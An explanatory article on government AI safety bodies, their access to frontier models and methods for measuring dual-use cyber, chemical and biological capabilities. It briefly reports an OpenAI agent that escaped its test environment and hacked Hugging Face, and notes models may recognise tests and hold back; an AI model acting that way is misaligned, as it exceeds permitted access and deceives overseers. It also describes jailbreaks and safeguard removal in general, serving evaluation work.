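# Government AI safety bodies and whether they should publish assessments of dual-use AI capabilities

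## What government AI safety bodies are and what "dual-use" means

A government AI safety body is a public organisation with technical staff that tests advanced artificial intelligence and works to reduce its risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union had joined a common network, each through such a body or an office that does similar work. The staff mostly run experiments on models that private companies build. For example, they might give a model access to a practice computer network and record how far it gets in breaking in. Both attackers and the people who defend real networks are interested in such findings. People therefore disagree about how much a government should publish, especially since the US government halted its public assessments of models in June 2026.

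*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the early British, American and Japanese bodies and found that all three were technical institutions inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general. None had regulatory powers, such as the power to fine a company or take a product off the market. The main activity of such institutes is safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves in areas such as cyber-attacks and chemical or biological misuse.

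### Frontier models, open weights and safeguards

Most of the models at issue are general-purpose. A user gives instructions in ordinary language, and the model writes text or code or, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The governments at the Bletchley summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in November 2023, applied the word to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted by Araujo and colleagues) and to some narrower systems with harmful abilities. The standard rises as the technology improves, so a model that counted as frontier at Bletchley would be unremarkable now, and testers have to keep replacing tests that have become too easy.

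Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse, cut off a customer or change the model after release. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can then recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses the American testing centre. If a test result is worrying, the developer can still fix a model kept on its own servers, but once the weights are public, the result mainly helps other people prepare.

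Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and they run filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Users may try to get past these measures with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to avoid refusals and filters. Safeguards are easier to remove from an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without the filters. A tester may therefore want to know what a model could do without safeguards, or how much effort it takes to defeat them. A very capable model with strong safeguards and a weak model with none may both look harmless to an ordinary user, so readers of test results need to know whether the tester measured the model's capabilities or its safeguards.

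### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is an ability that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. One example is the ability to find software flaws, some of which let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. Someone has to find such a flaw before anyone can repair or exploit it, and the search is much the same in either case. Testing a model's skill at finding flaws therefore shows how strong the skill is, but not who will use it. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on who gets the model first and how quickly the software's owners install repairs.

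The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, seeks to expand the ability to find software flaws for defense while punishing people who use it to attack. President Trump ordered several departments to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm flaws and coordinate the patches. He also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer.

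Chemistry models can also be dual-use. A model that predicts how poisonous a substance is helps a drug company discard dangerous candidates before they reach patients, but a poisoner could use the same predictions to choose a poison. But while a software maker can often release a patch within days, protection against a new chemical or biological threat may require detectors, treatments or vaccines that take months or years to develop. Arguments for publishing that rely on defenders fixing problems quickly are therefore much stronger for software than for biology.

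### How the bodies arose

The institutional model is usually credited to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the time of the Bletchley summit in November. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it inside NIST. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute's 2024 funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen, compared with dozens of researchers at the British one.

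Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, which had existed since 2022, and France set up an AI Evaluation Centre that put more emphasis on innovation. Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024, according to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024). Nine days later, representatives of ten governments and institutions met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's mission statement (2024) lists South Korea, Kenya and Australia among them. China was not a member. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by then, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it.

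The European Union takes part through its AI Office, which dates from 2024 and fits the pattern badly because it also enforces the EU's AI law. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argued that the AI Office is not an AI safety institute at all. It pointed out that the European Commission had designed the office for something else before giving it the role, and that more than 104 days after its launch the office still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit. That judgement concerns the office's first months, but the point about its double role still holds.

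### New names and new emphasis

Since the start of 2025 the word "safety" has disappeared from the names of the two founding institutes and of the network.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
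| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The British institute's remit narrowed when its name changed. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of 14 February 2025, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, disagreed, telling reporters that the cut risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops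 focus on bias in AI*. Both were partly right. Cyber, chemical and biological misuse had been central to the institute's testing well before the new name, as the 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues shows, but the government had now ruled out a subject that the institute could previously have studied. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and says it has moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

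The US body shifted towards industry when NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would be companies' "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's current tasks. Its other tasks include assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries and guarding American technology against what NIST regards as unnecessary regulation abroad. Testing for dual-use capabilities has therefore continued through the name changes, but the centre now has more purposes. Because it compares American models with Chinese ones, it may have reasons to publish or withhold assessments that have little to do with protecting the public.

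On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, wherever they had said "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gives SI the legal definition that AI already had. A NIST document on "SI systems" is therefore about AI in general, including today's models. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

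The network settled on its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Canada and Singapore still call their bodies AI safety institutes, and Canada's is also abbreviated CAISI.

### Rules, methods and results

People who argue about whether governments should be open about AI testing often mean different things by "open". A government can publish its rules for testing models, its testing methods, or the results for a named model, and it can publish any one of these without the others.

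The rules determine which models the government tests, at what point before release, who decides, and what happens after a high score. A government can publish some of these rules and keep others secret, as the United States did with Executive Order 14409. Under the published order, developers take part voluntarily, and the Director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". But the White House ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and setting the threshold for that label, so the public doesn't know what the threshold is.

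Governments publish a great deal about methods, the ways of carrying out and interpreting a test. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a CAISI draft, open for comment, on tests that a computer can run and score by itself. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the international network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed in July. The guidance covers topics such as how to choose a benchmark and how to draw out a model's full ability. In November, five months after the US halt on public assessments, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments on a draft about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other means they have.

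Even so, publishing the actual test questions is different from publishing a general procedure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute on the site of ISED, the country's industry ministry, advises evaluators to withhold working jailbreaks and test sets that contain detailed answers about weapons or cyber-attacks. It also gives a reason to withhold questions that are harmless. Published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the test, so an evaluator may want to keep even harmless questions private.

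Results are what the testers found about a particular model. A capability assessment is a document that reports what a model can do in a dual-use field and how the testers established it. NIST's list of publications includes an example, CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A description of methods can be useful without results, but a score is of little use to anyone outside the testing team without some account of the method. ISED's contributors want evaluators to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the numbers and any conflict of interest.

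Some of the disagreement over publication arises because people are talking about different kinds of material. Defenders of current US policy can call the government open by pointing to its drafts on method, while critics can call it secretive by pointing to the missing assessments, and both have their facts right. The risks of publishing also depend on the material. A developer who knows the exact threshold could build a model to land just under it. Published test questions can instruct an attacker or make the test unreliable. A criminal might use a named model's score to decide which model to try, but the same score might give a hospital's security staff their first notice that they need to hurry.

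Which of its rules, methods and results an AI safety body should publish depends partly on what the body is for. One that exists to advise ministers can do its work in confidential reports, whereas one that exists to warn hospitals and software makers has to tell them something. Early in 2026, the network's members listed what evaluators should share as an open question in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Canadian institute's answer that summer was to publish as much as possible by default and to choose deliberately what to withhold.

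## What the bodies do and how they get access to models

Araujo and colleagues sorted the work of the first institutes into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluations are part of all three. Researchers might devise a test of a model's ability to break into networks. If the test proves reliable, a standards agency can turn it into a common procedure, and institutes in different countries that follow the procedure can compare their results. When the study appeared in October 2024, only the British institute had published much about specific evaluations, while the American one had mostly published plans. The American body has since completed dozens of evaluations, many of them related to national security. The EU's AI Office has gained legal powers over developers that none of the first institutes had.

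### From access to advice

A government can test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro without the developer's permission. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, government testers can use the public product like any other customer. To test it before release, they need the company's consent or a legal right to access it.

The testers then look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could act on their own in ways people might struggle to control, and resisted jailbreaks. If the developer hears the results before release, it can still fix a safeguard or delay the launch.

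The findings also go to the rest of government. According to NIST's press release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST wants the tests to give the government a clear view of what AI can do and of "the state of international AI competition".

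The institutes turn some of what they learn into guidance for developers. In July 2024 the American institute published draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, including advice on setting risk thresholds and protecting models from theft. The institutes also do research that isn't about any particular model. The British institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. It has also studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting.

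Institutes also cooperate across borders. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. Araujo and colleagues warned that companies might not want governments to share sensitive information about their models freely with each other. Two years later, the US government itself tried to limit what American companies shared with Britain.

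### What each kind of access reveals

Testers who use the public product see what an ordinary customer would get, so a refusal shows only that the safeguards held against that request. This testing also happens after release, when criminals may already be using the model.

Testing a version of a model with weaker safeguards, or none, shows the model's underlying ability. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI such versions. The results indicate what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. Testers still need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

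Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. A tester who can read the full text can learn whether a model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge, made a slip that it would have avoided on a second attempt, or recognised the test and held back. The score is the same in each case, but only a lack of knowledge gives much reason to think the model harmless. Even the full text is imperfect evidence, because a model can leave out considerations that affected its answer.

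Access to the weights allows the most thorough testing. Testers can remove the model's refusals without the developer's help, study the calculations inside the model, and run it on a government's own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. That privacy is important if the questions contain weapons secrets. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, but NIST has not said whether any company has handed over its weights. Companies have good reason to hesitate, since a thief who copied the weights from a government computer could run the model indefinitely.

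Testers also need time, because learning how to get the best performance from a new model can take many attempts, especially on long tasks. Executive Order 14409 provides for a 30-day review window, but a team that receives a model a few days before launch may have time for little more than its automated tests.

### The American agreements

The US centre, CAISI, gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

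The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. CAISI left many of these evaluations unpublished, although some secondary accounts wrongly describe them all as published. NIST gave no figure for published reports. It also did not say how much work counts as one evaluation, so the total is a poor guide to how thoroughly CAISI examined any one model.

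The administration added more voluntary arrangements later in the year. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) as a set of voluntary safety commitments. In early December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Auditors could examine more models than a small government centre can. But a company that hires its own auditor has a say in who does the work and on what terms, which is a reason to keep a government tester as well.

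### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Office can require developers to provide what other bodies can only request. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Providers must notify the European Commission, which the office is part of, when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission can thus learn of a powerful model before the public does, even if the developer would not have volunteered the information. Providers must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the law's term for large-scale dangers.

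The AI Office may now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also have independent experts evaluate a model, with access to the source code, as Christoph notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

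Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period.

The office began using these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was asking about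 cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays the Euronews report, adds that the EU AI Office asked for more documents because it judged the ones the companies had volunteered insufficient. The British institute could also have asked for more documents, but it could not have fined a company for refusing.

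Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Up to early December, however, the office's known formal steps were requests for information, and no fine or recall had been reported.

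Even the European Commission still relies on cooperation for much of its work. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases that talking does not settle. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them a way to show compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed, though it still has to obey the law.

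The office also needs people who can use the access it obtains. A Commission official told Soares in July that 38 of the office's 145 staff worked in the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. With a safety team of 38, the office has little choice but to do so if it wants to test any model thoroughly.

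### Japan and China

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which sits within an agency of the economy ministry, took on a more modest job than its British and American counterparts. In 2024 it planned to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and help write standards, but to leave research and development to others. It also published a comparison of Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's risk management framework, which helps companies working in both countries see where the two overlap. An institute of this kind depends on results that its partners abroad share or publish for much of its knowledge about frontier models.

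By 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, a Chinese national standards committee called TC260 had issued technical guidance for testing what generative AI produces. Its list of risks includes some that would be familiar elsewhere, such as ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, and political ones, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The guidance also tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons. It prescribes no specific measures against these dual-use risks and leaves companies to decide what to do about them.

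### How far goodwill goes

Critics of the voluntary model argue that a body which depends on companies' goodwill cannot press them. There are cases on both sides.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of a jailbreak that government testers had found. Voluntary testing can therefore change a product. But both companies had their own reasons to fix these weaknesses, and neither had to give up a launch to do so. NIST says its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements" but doesn't name any. None of this shows that a tester without legal powers could persuade a company to hold back a model it wanted to sell.

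Araujo and colleagues suggest that government institutes still have some leverage, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk stricter rules later. How well this works depends on whether companies believe the threat. In April 2024 Politico reported that some developers were not giving the British institute the access it wanted, but the institute denied this.

The institute's position was weak in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1, a new model available only to a set of American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review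 frontier models.

Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna days earlier, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

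The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could then share models with Britain again, but they didn't have to. It was also too late for pre-release testing of any model that had come out in the meantime.

The critics are right that the British institute could not compel companies to give it access. But the refusals do not show that the companies were unwilling, since their own government had asked them to hold back. A British law that gave the institute a right to test models might have helped against a reluctant company. It would have helped less against a request from Washington, because the companies would have had to choose between two governments. The EU could face the same problem. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million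 fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

The US centre has no regulatory powers either, but it works for a government that has shown it can stop a release. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. CAISI's findings can therefore influence a company even if CAISI never publishes them, provided officials with the power to act read them and are willing to use that power.

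The British institute has no such backing against an American company. Publishing a critical result is one of its few ways to put pressure on a developer. But it also needs access to the developer's next model, and the developer can respond to an unwelcome report by offering less access or insisting on confidentiality.

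## How a dual-use capability is measured

Testers of dual-use capabilities usually begin by asking who might want to do harm, how they would do it, and which step stops them today. For example, a criminal gang may be able to trick an employee into opening an infected attachment but lack the skill to get from that computer to control of the company's whole network. A useful test then measures whether a model can supply the missing skill. If the model only helps with the attachment, the gang is hardly better off, even if the model scores highly on that step.

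Different attackers get stuck at different steps. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a paper on biological threats, a person working alone mainly gains information and troubleshooting help from a model, and still has to do the laboratory work. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more because its specialists have advanced laboratories. The paper recommends measuring each stage separately, from finding information to recovering from a failed experiment, and reporting uplift for each kind of user. A single figure for everyone could average a large effect on beginners with a small one on experts, and readers couldn't work out either effect from it.

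### From a threat to a conclusion about risk

The testers then turn the difficult step into a task they can set safely. In cybersecurity they can build a practice network, and in biology they can choose a harmless organism or a written exercise that calls for similar knowledge. The substitute always differs from the real thing in some way, and someone has to judge whether the difference matters. A model might do well with a common laboratory organism because thousands of published papers describe it, and much worse with a rare pathogen.

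The next stage is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Its answer to a single question in a chat window is a poor guide to what it can do with a command line, a place to keep notes and two days to work. Testers therefore write prompts, connect tools and decide how much time and computing power to allow. Testers usually have a deadline, while determined attackers would keep adjusting all of these, so a failure may only mean that nobody found the right set-up. A success does prove that the model has the ability under the conditions of the test.

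Some tasks are easy to score, such as whether the model obtained an administrator's password. Others need expert markers, who ideally don't know which answers came from which model or group. Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten looks weak on average, but it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A low success rate is less of an obstacle when each attempt costs a few dollars and the attacker can see at once whether it worked than in laboratory work, where an attempt can take weeks and use up scarce materials.

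Judging risk from a test score requires facts from outside the test, such as what attackers can already do and how well their targets are defended. Some developers set a threshold in advance. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Setting a threshold beforehand makes it harder to explain away an awkward result, although words like "many" and "hardened" still leave room for argument.

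### Question sets

Testing a model with a set of questions takes the least work, because a computer can put the same questions to dozens of models. The American company Scale AI built one such set, DualChem, with the US testing centre, CAISSI, and released it in October 2026. It has 600 questions on subjects including designing and making molecules, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions could plausibly come from either an honest chemist or someone who wants to poison people.

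Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. With 600 questions, the sampling error on a score of 50 percent is about 4 points either way, so chance alone does not explain the best models' lead. Scale also found large differences between the models' and the experts' ratings of how serious each question was. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

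DualChem measures both how well models can answer its questions and how readily they do. Sehwag also wanted to learn how much uplift a model could give a novice, but a question set gives only weak evidence of this because no novices take part. The best models get a third of the answers wrong. A trained chemist might spot these errors, but a beginner probably couldn't and might waste months on one of them.

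Scale keeps the questions private so that they stay out of later models' training data.

### Agent tasks

An agent task gives the model a goal and the tools to pursue it, and lets it work through many steps. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine biology experiments, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. Agent tasks can reveal abilities that a quiz would miss, such as noticing a mistake and trying another approach, but they take longer to build and run.

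The settings of an agent task can change what a success means. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, includes a task in which the model found and exploited a flaw in a common web browser. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's layers of protection, and explained that an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary installation. The model had still done something difficult, but a headline saying it had "hacked a browser" would have been wrong about the browser most people use.

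Agent tasks also become less informative over time. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the same model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws in its training data, and the new ones may be harder. The two scores aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed to the gap, but they do show that the perfect score was no longer informative.

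### The British cyber range report

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where attackers or defenders practise. It tests whether a model can link many steps, from exploring an unfamiliar network to taking it over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a British AI Security Institute (AISI) range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the results on the hardest so far.

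Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps over five months, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weakness planted for the models to find. The models had to gain administrator control of the research division's computers, with no guidance beyond that goal.

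| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra has 11 completed runs because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that it would always succeed. If the runs were independent, the result is compatible with any true success rate above about 74 percent. The difference between such a rate and certain success hardly matters to a defender, since an attacker could run the model again.

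*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main limitations of the finding, drawn from AISI's technical report. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A good security team might have noticed a 15-hour attack and stopped it. One of Windows' own protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A set-up error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world, which should have been an early step.

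Even with the setup error, the network was not easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran as a control, failed every time. Other limits may mean that the results understate what the models can do. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services, old equipment and real users that most organisations have, which can give an attacker extra ways in as well as extra obstacles.

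AISI said that its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold. The results fit the part of the definition about attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal, though it is less clear that the target was "hardened", because people in a well-run organisation respond to alarms and nobody did in Zero Energy. The report is strong evidence that the models can break into a carefully configured network by themselves, but whether they could do so unnoticed is still unknown.

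### Uplift studies with people

A controlled uplift study measures how much a model helps people, whereas question sets, agent tasks and cyber ranges mostly measure what it can do by itself. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with a model and the internet and the other with only the internet, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and effort, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the model.

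Comparing a model with the internet is essential because much dangerous information is already in libraries and online. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes this comparison in its definition of material uplift. It also summarises earlier trials, including one in which the research organisation RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a model from the summer of 2023 and some without. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

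Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. The volunteers tried five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a laboratory virus not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven volunteers could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

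The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models made no detectable difference on this measure, but they did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, the model group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned main result.

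The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of volunteers to finish without models and 40 percent to finish with them. So few finished in either group that, as they later calculated, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The volunteers also may not have used the models well. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

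By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that on biology tasks done on a computer, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of four tests, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can write the answer to a problem on a screen but can't do the laboratory work, where a wrong suggestion can set a beginner back several days. Together, they suggest that success at computer tasks is a poor predictor of success in the laboratory, at least for beginners using models from 2025.

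### What "no significant uplift" means

Results like those of Hong and colleagues are often reported to the public as "no significant uplift", which is easy to mistake for "no uplift". In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each group, 10 succeed without the model (20 percent) and 16 succeed with it (32 percent). The model group is 12 percentage points ahead, but with groups this small the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

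With groups this small, chance alone could produce a 12-point gap. The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, which here is the square root of (0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) + (0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 50), or about 0.087. An approximate 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 17 points, on either side of the observed gap, from about -5 to +29 points. Because the interval includes zero, a researcher would report that the difference was not statistically significant.

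The same interval includes an increase of 29 points, which would more than double the success rate, so the trial is compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that helps them a great deal. If the true effect were 12 points, a trial of this size would miss it about 70 percent of the time. The researchers would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Few trials of dangerous skills come near that size, because suitable volunteers, laboratories and supervisors are expensive.

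To show that a model is safe, a government therefore needs to test whether uplift is below an unacceptable level. It can set that level beforehand, say at 10 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. The hypothetical trial fails this check, even though its result was "not significant".

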